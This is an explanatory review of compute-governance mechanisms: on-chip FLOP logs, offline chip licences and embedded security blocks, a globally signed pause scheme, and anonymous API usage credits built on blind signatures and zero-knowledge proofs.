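A single running total would be simpler, but it would count the same work more than once. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

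| Step | Single running total | Log with an entry for each source |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A holds 2,000 | A holds {A: 2,000} |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 FLOP | B holds 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | B holds {A: 2,000, B: 1,000} |
| A receives B's result | A holds 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A holds {A: 2,000, B: 1,000}, total 3,000 |

The true figure is 3,000, but the running total reaches 5,000 because A adds B's total to its own, and B's total already includes A's first 2,000 operations. If A and B each sent one more message without doing more work, the running total would climb to 13,000. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, and the error grows with every exchange, so the total would soon be meaningless. Keeping the larger of two running totals would instead undercount, since two chips that had each done 2,000 operations independently would appear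 to have done 2,000 between them.

The logs are small. A session ID takes 16 bytes and a count takes 12, so a log of a million sources needs about 28 megabytes, and a log for a 10,000-chip cluster needs about 280 kilobytes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full record of every operation would take 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, or 10 gigabytes a second for a million chips, which is more than a solid-state drive can write. A FLOP total is one of the few facts about a large run that every device in it could track on its own.

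Attaching the 30-megabyte log to every message still adds about 0.3 milliseconds per message over an 800-gigabit-per-second link. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant because chips typically exchange gigabytes of data. That is reasonable for large transfers, but a 30-megabyte message would double in size. They suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the logs from groups of chips where the log becomes a burden.

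A chip can go on computing while it sends a long message, so the end of the message might contain work done after the interlock wrote the log at the front. The interlock therefore overstates the count slightly. If the chip has done 2,000 operations, the log might give 2,100, and the interlock halts the stream if the chip reaches 2,100 before the message ends. The interlock also holds back incoming data until the outgoing message is complete, so that another chip's work cannot enter the message unrecorded. The overstatement doesn't build up, because receivers keep the highest count for each source rather than adding successive counts.

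Training data from outside arrives without a log, so a developer could disguise the results of an earlier run as outside data. The interlock therefore records the amount of incoming data and a hash of it, which an auditor can check later.

A certificate listing 10,000 session IDs would reveal the size of the company's cluster and how it divided the work. The guarantee processors can instead add up the log and sign a shorter statement that the model weights with a particular hash took less than 10^25 FLOP to produce. The official in Brussels could check the signature without learning anything else. If the count is right, there is no need to argue over whether the chips ran at 35% or 50% of their peak speed.

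That statement covers one model. To show that it trained no larger model in secret, the company would have to produce statements for all its work and show that they add up to the full capacity of its chips, including idle time. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting, a stricter use of the term than that of Heim and colleagues, who use it for converting chip-hours into FLOP. The stricter method works only for chips that have guarantee processors and that the regulator knows about.

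The algorithm's total also differs from the legal one. It includes everything a chip has done since its last restart, so a chip that served customers for a week before joining a training run would add that week to the model's total unless the operator restarted it first. The algorithm can also miss compute that the Commission counts, such as the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded. A chip that generated samples and rejected all of them might never send anything, and its work would then appear in no other chip's log. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this exception. A regulator could probably accept both errors, but the certificate wouldn't replace the Commission's rules about what to include.

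### What the design assumes

Petrie and Aarne openly assume the most important input, an accurate count of each chip's own FLOP. They say it could come from performance counters, from the instructions sent to the chip, or from an estimate based on power use. The interlock can record what goes into and out of the chip, but not the arithmetic inside it. The interlock's great appeal is that nobody needs to trust the inside of the AI chip, but using performance counters means trusting the chip to count correctly, and using instructions means trusting it to execute exactly the instructions it receives. Power use gives only a rough estimate. If every local count is 20% too low, the total will also be 20% too low but will still carry a valid signature.

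Recomputing random samples can confirm that a chip performed the operations its owner declared, but it does not reveal undeclared operations, which are what a developer near a threshold would want to hide. A crude alternative is to assume that each chip has run at its peak speed for every second since it was switched on. This requires only a trustworthy clock, but if chips run at 40% of their peak, the estimated total is 2.5 times the true one. A developer could accept that overestimate only if its true total were well below the threshold.

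The second assumption is that the interlock won't slow training much. Ansari notes that no published work has addressed how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne's encryption figures cover part of this, but they are estimates of computing effort, not measurements of delay. The rule about holding back incoming data may cause the most trouble, because developers arrange training so that chips compute and communicate at the same time. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers would tolerate an overhead of roughly 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with strong political backing.

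The algorithm also needs a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but an interlock would have to control data and keep logs. In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million research programme to build the enclosure, the processor and the checking software. They expect deployment to take years even if integration is easy.

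### Work in 2026

One of the more concrete designs of 2026 does without the guarantee processor. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) argue that rival states would find it difficult to trust the same chip, although open designs and supply chains could help. They cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against the most capable adversaries. For example, a saboteur could alter a few transistors in ways that are very hard to detect and impossible to repair after delivery.

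The device sits where a data centre connects to the outside world. It hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the foreign inspectors. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, let each side watch the other's equipment, so the developer can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered them. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose numbers that hide a message. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching data and repeat the computation in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 such challenges would have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

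This system makes it harder for a developer to get the results of undeclared work out of the building. It doesn't count FLOP, but it might be almost as useful to a treaty inspector as a system that does. A developer can still get data out by hiding it in small random variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a developer with a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could smuggle out 40 megabits a second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. They suggest making the models' calculations exactly repeatable, which would close most of this channel.

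Cankaya and colleagues have so far run the design only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that performs similar filtering at full speed, so the gap looks more like an ordinary engineering problem than a fundamental obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. They are also working on taps inside the cluster, which would capture the traffic between chips that the flexHEG interlock is meant to record. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a review published in November, lists reliably recording traffic as it crosses the network as one of seven open problems.

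Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found on-chip verification in four. All four also include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements taken outside the chip. Combining methods is sensible because each can catch some failures of the others, but it weakens the claim that on-chip devices could replace inspectors. A reliable chip would more likely let inspectors visit less often and see less when they do. Many AI chips already in use lack suitable security hardware, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether external measurements could cover all of them.

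## The case for local meters with centrally issued licences

A chip that counts its own work perfectly doesn't help a regulator if a smuggler owns it, because the smuggler will never send in the reading. Offline licensing gives every owner a reason to keep contacting the issuer, because the chip stops when its allowance runs out and only the issuer can grant more.

A chip has to stop by default, because a regulator can't rely on sending a shutdown signal to a stolen chip that may be in an unknown place, behind shielding and disconnected from the internet. Engineers call this design a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

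Aarne, Fist and Withers, and separately Kulp and colleagues at RAND, proposed the idea in January 2024. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) then worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver by updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's hardware, even on chips already sold.

### How the chip checks a licence

A licence in this design is a small file containing a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's circuits), the ID of one chip, the licence's own ID number and the regulator's signature. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

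1. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so the owner can't substitute a different key.
2. The chip looks in its memory for a licence. If it finds none, it sends a message asking for one and does no computation.
3. If it finds one, it checks that the chip ID matches its own, that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for instance) and that the signature is valid.
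4. It records the licence ID in memory that the owner can't easily alter. Because this happens before any work begins, the owner can't cut the power at the end and use the licence again.
5. It adds the allowance to its meter and starts work.
6. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

Because the ID numbers only go up, the chip has to remember only the highest one, not every licence it has used. It can also store several licences in advance, so work doesn't stop each time one runs out.

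Petrie chose clock cycles over FLOP because every AI chip can count them, they closely track hours of use, and a chip with several clocks can detect tampering by comparing the clocks. Cycles also suit the design's limited aim of turning chips on or off. A cycle count still limits the work a chip can do. At the peak speed that the European Commission uses for the H100, the example licence allows at most about 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP, and a chip running at 40% of its peak would do 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

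The design needs the following hardware.

| Feature | What it prevents | Importance, according to Petrie |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Running altered firmware, or an older version without the licence check | High |
| Permanent memory that is hard to alter | Using a licence twice, or on a different chip | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
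| Attestation of the firmware version and of licences used | Keeping insecure firmware, or saving up licences | Medium |
| Several separate meters | Tampering with one meter unnoticed | Medium |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-proof packaging | Altering the chip without an inspector noticing | Medium |

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot and rollback protection, which stops a chip from running firmware older than a set version. Petrie infers from this that the chip also has some protected memory. That memory may consist of fuses that the chip can burn only once, with tens or perhaps hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses, burned one for each licence and lasted five years, its licences would have to average at least 18 days. A chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance and has to use another licence, so restarts would use up the fuses faster. Capacitor-backed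 memory, which O'Gara and colleagues suggest for secure meters, could save the remaining allowance, but a firmware update can't add it.

Petrie's alternative for chips without suitable memory is for the chip to generate a random number at each start, which the regulator signs and returns. An old signature won't match the new number, so the chip doesn't have to keep any record between restarts. However, the regulator has to respond every time a chip restarts, which brings the scheme closer to centralised accounting.

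Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, with deployment possible within a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives one to three years. It rates firmware licences as very unlikely to withstand attack by a state, though security cameras around the chips might help. It also considers the H100's rollback protection probably too weak. More than two years after Petrie's estimate, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, listed ten checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. Offline licensing is not among them, but this is only weak evidence against it, since they were looking for ways to detect violations, not to stop chips from working.

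### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware design has a single licence check, so an attacker who gets past it unlocks the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary function, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right, and checks its own licences.

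A block's allowance starts at zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the issuer. The issuer signs the nonce and sends it back as a licence. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function and the chip's calculations go wrong.

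The nonce prevents old licences from being reused. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences per block per day for five years, there would be about 3.7 × 10^13 licences, and the chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25. The blocks also hold no secret for an attacker to extract, because the only key on the chip is the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer wires permanently into the circuit.

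Most of a block's area goes to checking signatures. A compact circuit for this takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie estimates that the whole block needs under 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

An attacker usually needs only one success, but here they would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them, and then repeat the work on thousands of chips. However, Ansari points out that the blocks are spread across the chip's surface with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

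Petrie would also mix several types of block, so that one flaw could not unlock them all. One type uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the issuer a copy, and a valid licence consists of 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. About 100 licences over five years would expose at most half the secret. A forger would then have to guess around 25 of the 50 bits, which would take about a year at one guess a second. Petrie suggests monthly licences for these blocks, because daily ones could expose all 10,000 bits in as little as 200 days.

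Embedded blocks need more contact with the issuer than the firmware design does. A regulator can issue firmware licences months ahead, but a block has to produce its nonce first, and it needs a new licence after every loss of power. The nonces also have to be sent out of the data centre. Petrie estimates that they total about 10 kilobytes, though 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would send 160 kilobytes per chip. The amount is small, but encrypted secrets look just like random numbers, so a company that keeps its data centre offline for security may well object to sending them.

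A design flaw in the blocks could also disable chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. The blocks can only go into new chips. Designing those chips takes years, and replacing the old ones takes longer.

### How long a licence should last

Suppose a licence allows 10^21 FLOP and a chip runs at 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, about 40% of an H100's peak.

10^21 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

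A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use 100,000 of these licences. It could use one on each of 100,000 chips over 29 days, or ten on each of 10,000 chips over about 290 days.

The issuer's log then provides an upper limit on compute without anyone reading a meter. A company with 8,000 such licences can't have done more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP on its licensed chips, so the official in Brussels would know that it was below the 10^25 threshold. The limit doesn't cover chips outside the scheme, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that an evader could add older, unregistered chips to a training run and push it over a threshold without the regulator's knowledge. Petrie's suggestions for bringing in chips already in use include legally requiring owners to install the new firmware and making the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty.

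A shorter licence lets the issuer stop a cluster sooner but requires more renewals. The figures below are for a cluster of 100,000 chips at the same speed.

| Length of licence | FLOP per licence | Licences per year | FLOP the cluster could still perform after renewals stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^19 | 36.5 million | up to 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10^20 | 5.2 million | up to 2.4 × 10^25 |
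| 29 days | 10^21 | 1.3 million | up to 10^26 |
| 1 year | 1.3 × 10^22 | 100,000 | up to 1.3 × 10^27 |

The last column assumes that every chip has just received a new licence. If renewal dates are spread evenly, the cluster could do about half as much computation. Even so, month-long licences look too long for an emergency, because a cluster of this size could start and finish a 10^26 run after the regulator had decided to stop it.

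Saved licences lengthen the delay further. An owner who has saved six monthly licences for each chip can keep running them for six months after the issuer stops renewing. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. An expiry date on each licence would also work, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't set back.

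The risk of a missed delivery burdens operators more than the number of licence files, since software can handle most renewals. Chips in a training run wait for one another's results, so one chip without a licence could hold up thousands. In a later paper, Petrie recommends licences that last at least several days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or bring the licences in on a storage device. O'Gara and colleagues describe a gentler penalty, in which an unlicensed chip slows down or loses one ability, such as fast memory transfers. They treat the best size for a licence as an open question.

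In Petrie's firmware proposal, the regulator would decide who gets licences and sign them, and the chipmaker could deliver them from its existing servers. Petrie would not let the chipmaker decide, because a company that depends on its customers' goodwill has a reason not to refuse them licences.

### One signature for all chips

Chip-specific licences let an issuer cut off a thief or a sanctioned company while everyone else carries on working, but they also let it favour its friends. In *d/acc* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a scheme that would prevent both. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that keeps it running only if it receives three signatures each week, all from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same three signatures would work for every machine in the world,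 so the signers could not keep one data centre running without keeping all of them running.

Buterin prefers making people legally liable for harm caused by AI, and offers the signatures as a stronger measure in case liability is not enough. They are meant to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, giving people more time to prepare. Buterin considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from ordinary safety laws. An all-or-nothing signature would make such exemptions technically difficult. The scheme would exclude consumer devices, and Buterin expects the nuisance of a weekly check to discourage anyone from extending it to them.

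This would be far easier to run than individual licensing. Three signatures a week come to 156 a year for the entire world, whereas weekly licences for one cluster of 100,000 chips come to 5.2 million a year. The signers also wouldn't need a list of chips or owners.

However, the scheme measures weeks rather than computation, so it can't help with a compute threshold. It can't support export controls either, because a smuggled chip would accept the same signatures as a legal one. The chip would also need a clock that keeps running when the power is off. Otherwise an owner could leave a machine switched off for a year, save the 52 sets of signatures, and use them one after another during a pause. The random numbers that prevent reuse in Petrie's designs would not help, because they tie each licence to one device, while this scheme uses the same signatures for every device.

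Buterin calls the idea a stopgap, arguing that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### The compute pause button

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop only training runs that exceed a set amount of compute. Offline licensing is one of the plan's eleven measures, which also include limits on how many chips can work together, identity checks on cloud customers, and quotas on chip production. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that technical controls, tracking and law are all needed because each fails without the others.

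In their version, a national regulator or treaty body sets a FLOP quota for each chip. Licences would normally renew automatically, but the issuer could refuse renewal if the chip had moved to a forbidden country, if its owner had links to a banned organisation, or if new export rules applied. In an emergency, it could stop all renewals. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider the firmware version easy to introduce and, like Petrie, expect it to take less than a year to develop, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low.

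One precedent cited for this design is Intel On Demand, which lets customers who own certain Intel Xeon processors buy a licence that unlocks features already in the chip. It shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware that enforces signed licences. Intel's case is much easier, though, because customers who don't pay lose only an optional feature, and a company that broke the lock would only save some money, whereas one that broke the lock on an AI chip could escape a treaty.

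A basic licence also poorly suits the plan's aim of pausing only large training runs. A chip in a forbidden run might use 10^21 FLOP in a month, and so might a chip answering customers' questions. If the issuer stopped renewing licences to halt the training run, it would also shut down the chips answering questions.

### Licences that depend on what the chip is doing

The main objection to offline licensing is that a licence limits the amount of work but not its purpose. Petrie accepts this limitation in the firmware design and leaves finer control to later updates.

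Supporters reply that the issuer can ask for evidence before it renews a licence. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, renewal could depend on chips reporting their activity, their location, or their compliance with other limits. Location may be the easiest to start with. Avellar and Grunewald describe, and rate as highly effective, a check that uses chips' existing attestation features to measure how quickly a chip answers trusted servers whose positions are known. Without a location check, a front company could keep applying for licences and forward them to chips it had smuggled abroad.

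Evidence about activity is harder to get, but licences can at least make it difficult to withhold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes an option in which chips produce certificates describing their work and periodically hand them over. A chip that doesn't receive confirmation in time loses some of its functions, so a company that hid the record of a secret run would lose some use of the chips that performed it.

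The issuer sees this evidence only after the chip has done the work, so the length of the licence determines how much work the chip can do before anyone checks. With 29-day licences, a cluster of 100,000 chips could complete a 10^26 run before its first renewal. With weekly licences, the run would need four renewals, giving the issuer four chances to notice and stop it. The evidence also has to be good enough to act on. If it is only the operator's own description of the work, the issuer is again relying on self-reporting, although it can now refuse renewal to an operator that reports nothing.

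The alternative is to approve the work in advance. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could do ordinary work without a licence and require one only for very large training runs. The developer would receive the licence after passing an audit. A licence could also cover one specific run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the chips assigned to a run would start only once all the parties had approved the workload. Petrie's paper on security blocks mentions a similar extension, with licences that work only for particular model weights.

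Approval in advance would answer the objection directly, and it would let an issuer pause large training runs while chatbots and weather forecasts continued. But the chip would have to identify which job it was running, which a counter can't do. That would require something like the guarantee processor, which nobody has yet built in the required form. The licences that engineers could introduce soonest therefore control only how much a chip computes.

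## The case for anonymous usage credits on AI APIs

An API company normally counts a customer's use under an API key, so its billing records can also show everything that customer has asked. If someone asks a chatbot about local restaurants one day and how to overthrow their government the next, the company can link both questions to the same account. With anonymous usage credits, the company could still count each request and get paid for it, but it couldn't tell which customer was paying or link that customer's requests to each other.

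Cryptographers solved much of this problem decades ago, when they were trying to build electronic cash.

### Electronic cash

*Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (Chaum, 1983) proposes a payment system in which a coin is a random number with a bank's blind signature on it. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) summarises how a customer, Alice, would spend a coin at Bob's shop. The bank takes a dollar from her account when it signs the coin. When she gives the coin to Bob, he immediately contacts the bank, which pays him if the coin is not on its list of spent coins.

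The blind signature prevents the bank from connecting Bob's deposit with Alice's withdrawal, even with Bob's help. But the bank has to answer during every sale. In *Achieving Electronic Privacy*, Chaum thought this might be acceptable for large sums but far too expensive for someone buying a newspaper.

Chaum, Fiat and Naor removed the need to call the bank by splitting Alice's account number into two halves and hiding both inside the coin. Suppose the account number is 1011. Alice picks 0110 at random and compares the two numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. Neither 0110 nor 1101 alone reveals anything about the account number, but comparing them in the same way gives back 1011.

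A coin contains many such pairs, each made with a new random number. When Alice pays, the shop sends her a random string of zeros and ones that determines which half of each pair she opens. One payment reveals only one half of each pair, so Alice stays anonymous. If she spends the coin again, the second shop sends a different string. Wherever the two strings differ, the bank receives both halves of a pair and can read her account number. With 20 pairs, the chance that two random strings are identical is about one in a million.

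Since the bank signs the coin blind, Alice might try to hide a false account number in it. To prevent this, she has to send the bank twice as many blinded pairs as the coin needs, and the bank chooses half of them for her to open. It signs the rest only if the opened ones are correct. Alice could also conspire with a second shopkeeper, Charlie, who would send the bank a copy of Bob's record. The bank would know that one of the shopkeepers was lying but not which, and it would have only one half of each pair. Each shop therefore gets its own fixed string, so Charlie can't pass off answers to Bob's string as his own.

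This system catches Alice only after both shops have handed over the goods, so it works only if the bank can find her and make her pay. Chaum, partly with Torben Pedersen, also developed a way to stop her in advance. The customer's wallet, a small computer, contains a tamper-resistant chip called an observer. A shop accepts a coin only with the observer's signed statement that the coin is for this shop at this time, and the observer signs only one such statement per coin. The wallet relays and checks everything the observer sends, so the chip can't secretly identify the customer. *Stefan Brands' System of Digital Cash* (Grabbe, 1997) explains how Brands later combined the two methods. The observer prevents double-spending, and if someone breaks the observer, the bank can still identify anyone who spends a coin twice.

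| Type of coin | What deals with a second spend | When | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online coin | The bank's list of spent coins | Before the sale | A connection to the bank |
| Offline coin that exposes cheats | The bank's comparison of deposits | After both sales | The bank's power to punish |
| Offline coin with an observer | A chip in the customer's wallet | Before the sale | The chip's resistance to tampering |

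This is the simplest form of the choice between centralised and distributed accounting, because the only fact to record is whether someone has already spent the coin. The bank either keeps that record itself or has to trust a device the customer holds, much as a regulator has to trust the memory where a licensed AI chip stores its last licence number.

The choice is much easier for an API because the provider both issues the credits and accepts them, and customers already have to contact it to get an answer from the model. The online check that was too expensive for a newspaper is one more database lookup for an API provider. The provider can therefore keep the list of spent credits itself, and customers' computers don't need a trusted chip.

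### From single tokens to a balance

The simplest API credit is a blind-signed coin that pays for one request. Privacy Pass, an existing internet standard, works this way. Websites use it mainly to limit a visitor's requests without learning who the visitor is.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes several limitations. With a common form of RSA, each token requires 256 bytes in each direction, or about half a megabyte for 1,000 tokens. The issuer also can't cancel tokens it has handed out, because it doesn't know which belong to whom. A bigger inconvenience for AI services is that every token has the same value. A one-line translation may cost a small fraction of a cent and a long research task several dollars, so customers need to be able to pay different amounts and get change.

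If a provider wrote the customer's balance on a token and signed a new token after each request, it would have to read the balance to update it, and an unusual balance would identify the customer almost as well as a name. For example, if only one customer had 7,413 credits yesterday and spent 13 of them, the provider would know who arrived today with 7,400.

### Anonymous Credit Tokens

In *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, Schlesinger and Katz (2026) solve this problem with a token whose balance the issuer can change without seeing it. They published the design as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. Both work at Google. A working copy from March 2026 adds a third author, Faz-Hernandez of Cloudflare (Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez, 2026).

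Suppose Alice wants to buy 1,000 credits.

1. Her software picks a random nullifier k and a second random number r. It combines them into K = k·H2 + r·H3, where H2 and H3 are public points on an elliptic curve. K commits her to both numbers without revealing either.
2. Alice pays and sends K to the issuer.
3. The issuer adds the number of credits c and signs the result:

A = (G + c·H1 + ctx·H4 + K) × 1/(e + sk)

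G, H1 and H4 are also public points, e is a random number, and sk is the issuer's private key. The label ctx identifies what the credits are for, such as a particular service or month. The issuer now knows that it sold Alice 1,000 credits, but it doesn't know k.

She then makes a call that costs 50 credits.

1. Her software reveals k and the amount, 50.
2. It gives a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a signed token with this nullifier and at least 50 credits. It first multiplies the signature by random numbers, so the issuer can't recognise it.
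3. It also sends a commitment to the remaining 950 credits and a new nullifier, both hidden.
4. The issuer checks that k is not on its list of used nullifiers, adds it, and signs the commitment. Alice now has a new token worth 950 credits.

The issuer takes part in every payment but can't connect one payment with another. When Alice spends the second token, the issuer sees a nullifier it has never seen and a signature it doesn't recognise. This privacy doesn't depend on any calculation being hard, so more computing power won't help the issuer. According to Schlesinger and Katz, even a large quantum computer could not link the payments, though it could be used to forge tokens.

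The proof must also show that the remaining balance isn't negative. The arithmetic wraps around at a number of about 76 digits, so a customer who spent 1,001 credits from a token worth 1,000 would be left with an enormous balance instead of a debt. Alice's software prevents this by committing to each binary digit of the remaining balance and proving that each is 0 or 1. Ten binary digits can represent only balances up to 1,023, so a wrapped-around balance would fail the check.

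For a language model, nobody knows the exact cost until the answer is complete. The issuer can therefore return unused credits as part of the new token. With c for the old balance, s for the amount put up and t for the amount returned, the new balance is

c − s + t

If Alice puts up 50 credits and the answer costs 12, the issuer returns 38 and her new token is worth 1,000 − 50 + 38 = 988.

An issuer could use the ctx label to track Alice. The label carries over to each new token and is visible at every payment, so a label unique to her would let the issuer link her payments indefinitely. For full unlinkability, Schlesinger and Katz require issuers to give the same label to everyone who uses the same service or buys in the same period. Alice can see her own label, but she'd need some way to compare it with other customers' labels to know that the issuer had followed this rule. The issuer also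 sees the amount of each payment. Network addresses, timing or the prompts themselves may identify Alice.

The design also has practical drawbacks. A token can pay for only one request at a time, because the issuer sends the next token only after processing the last payment. Software that sends twenty requests at once would need twenty tokens. If the connection breaks after the issuer has recorded k but before Alice receives her new token, she could lose the whole balance, so the issuer must keep its reply for her to collect later.

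Yun (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, describes an alternative credential that can be used many times in parallel, up to a fixed limit. It suits a simple cap on requests, but the issuer can't revoke it. Anonymous credit tokens allow only one request at a time. Schlesinger, in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, considers this an advantage because it limits what a single user or bot can do at once. The restriction also lets an issuer stop an abuser by declining to sign the next token.

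The extra computation is unlikely to matter for AI, because a language model often takes seconds to answer. In Cloudflare's tests with a limit of 1,000 credits, each payment took about 1.7 milliseconds on the customer's side and 1.8 milliseconds on the server, and the customer's message was under two kilobytes. The list of used nullifiers grows by 32 bytes per payment, so a billion payments would need about 32 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

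### What the provider can still count

Anonymous credits hide who spent each credit, but the issuer still knows how many each customer bought. It can check identities at the point of sale and limit purchases. If a credit pays for 1,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters, it represents about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so a customer who bought 1,000 credits can't have used more than 2 × 10^17 FLOP with them. As with offline licences, the issuer's log gives an upper limit on use.

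But the limit applies to the credits, whoever holds them. Schlesinger and Katz let customers spend zero credits to get a new token that has the same balance and can't be traced to the old one. They suggest this as a safe way to hand a token to someone else. A company that passed the identity checks could therefore buy credits and give them to one that would have failed, and the issuer would see nothing unusual when the second company spent them.

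An outside inspector would also find it hard to audit the spending. Checking a payment requires the issuer's private key, so a regulator would have to obtain the key or accept the provider's word for how many credits customers had spent. Schlesinger and Katz chose this version because it is faster. Cloudflare notes that other versions could let anyone check a payment, with some extra computation.

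### Deposits and numbered tickets

In *ZK API Usage Credits* (2026), Crapis and Buterin proposed that the customer deposit money in a smart contract instead of with the provider. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them only under fixed rules. Paying through a blockchain for each request would be slow and expensive, and the payments would be public. In their design, a customer can make hundreds or thousands of calls after one deposit, without another blockchain transaction.

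The customer's software creates a secret key k and deposits an amount D. The contract records a hash of k on a public list of depositors. Each call then uses the next numbered ticket, i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The provider sets a maximum price per call, C_max, and afterwards sends the customer a signed refund for the unused part. R is the total of the refunds so far. With each call, the customer proves in zero knowledge that their key is on the list, that the provider signed the refunds, and that

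(i + 1) × C_max ≤ D + R

The left side is what all the calls so far, including this one, would cost at the maximum price. The right side is the deposit plus everything the provider has returned. The provider learns that the rule holds but doesn't see the ticket number, the refund total or which depositor is calling.

Suppose the deposit is 100, the maximum price per call is 1 and each call costs 0.2, so each refund is 0.8. The figures below assume that the customer waits for each refund before making the next call.

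| Calls completed | Refunds R | D + R | Left side for the next call | Next call allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 101 | Yes |
| 400 | 320 | 420 | 401 | Yes |
| 495 | 396 | 496 | 496 | Yes |
| 496 | 396.8 | 496.8 | 497 | No |

The customer can make 496 calls, compared with 100 without refunds. The 496 calls cost 99.2 in total. The remaining 0.8 would pay for four more at the usual price, but it doesn't cover the maximum price of one. Unlike an Anonymous Credit Token, the deposit also allows parallel calls. The customer could send the first 100 at once, then another 80 after all the refunds arrived.

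The rule works only if each refund is counted once, for the customer who received it. In the version first posted, the proof checks the provider's signature on each refund and adds up the amounts. That alone wouldn't stop a customer from listing the same refund twice or using another customer's. Crapis and Buterin mention that the provider could also sign a unique request number. If that number were the call's nullifier, the proof could check that every refund appeared once and belonged to the right customer.

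### How a reused ticket reveals the key

Crapis and Buterin add a penalty for double-spending, using a technique known as a rate-limit nullifier. With each call, the customer sends two numbers, x and y. The first is a hash of the message, and the second is

y = k + a × x

where k is the secret key and a is a hash of the key and the ticket number. This is the equation of a straight line. The nullifier is a hash of a, so it's always the same for a given ticket.

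Take k = 7 and a = 3. A message with x = 2 gives y = 13. Many lines pass through a single point, so the provider can't work out k. If the customer uses the same ticket for a second message, with x = 5, then y = 22. The provider sees the same nullifier twice and now has two points on the same line.

a = (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3

k = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7

Anyone who knows k can claim the customer's deposit. Real keys are far too large to guess, but the calculation is just as easy with them. Honest customers are safe because each ticket has its own value of a, so points from different tickets lie on different lines. Sending the same message again after a lost connection is also safe, because it produces the same point.

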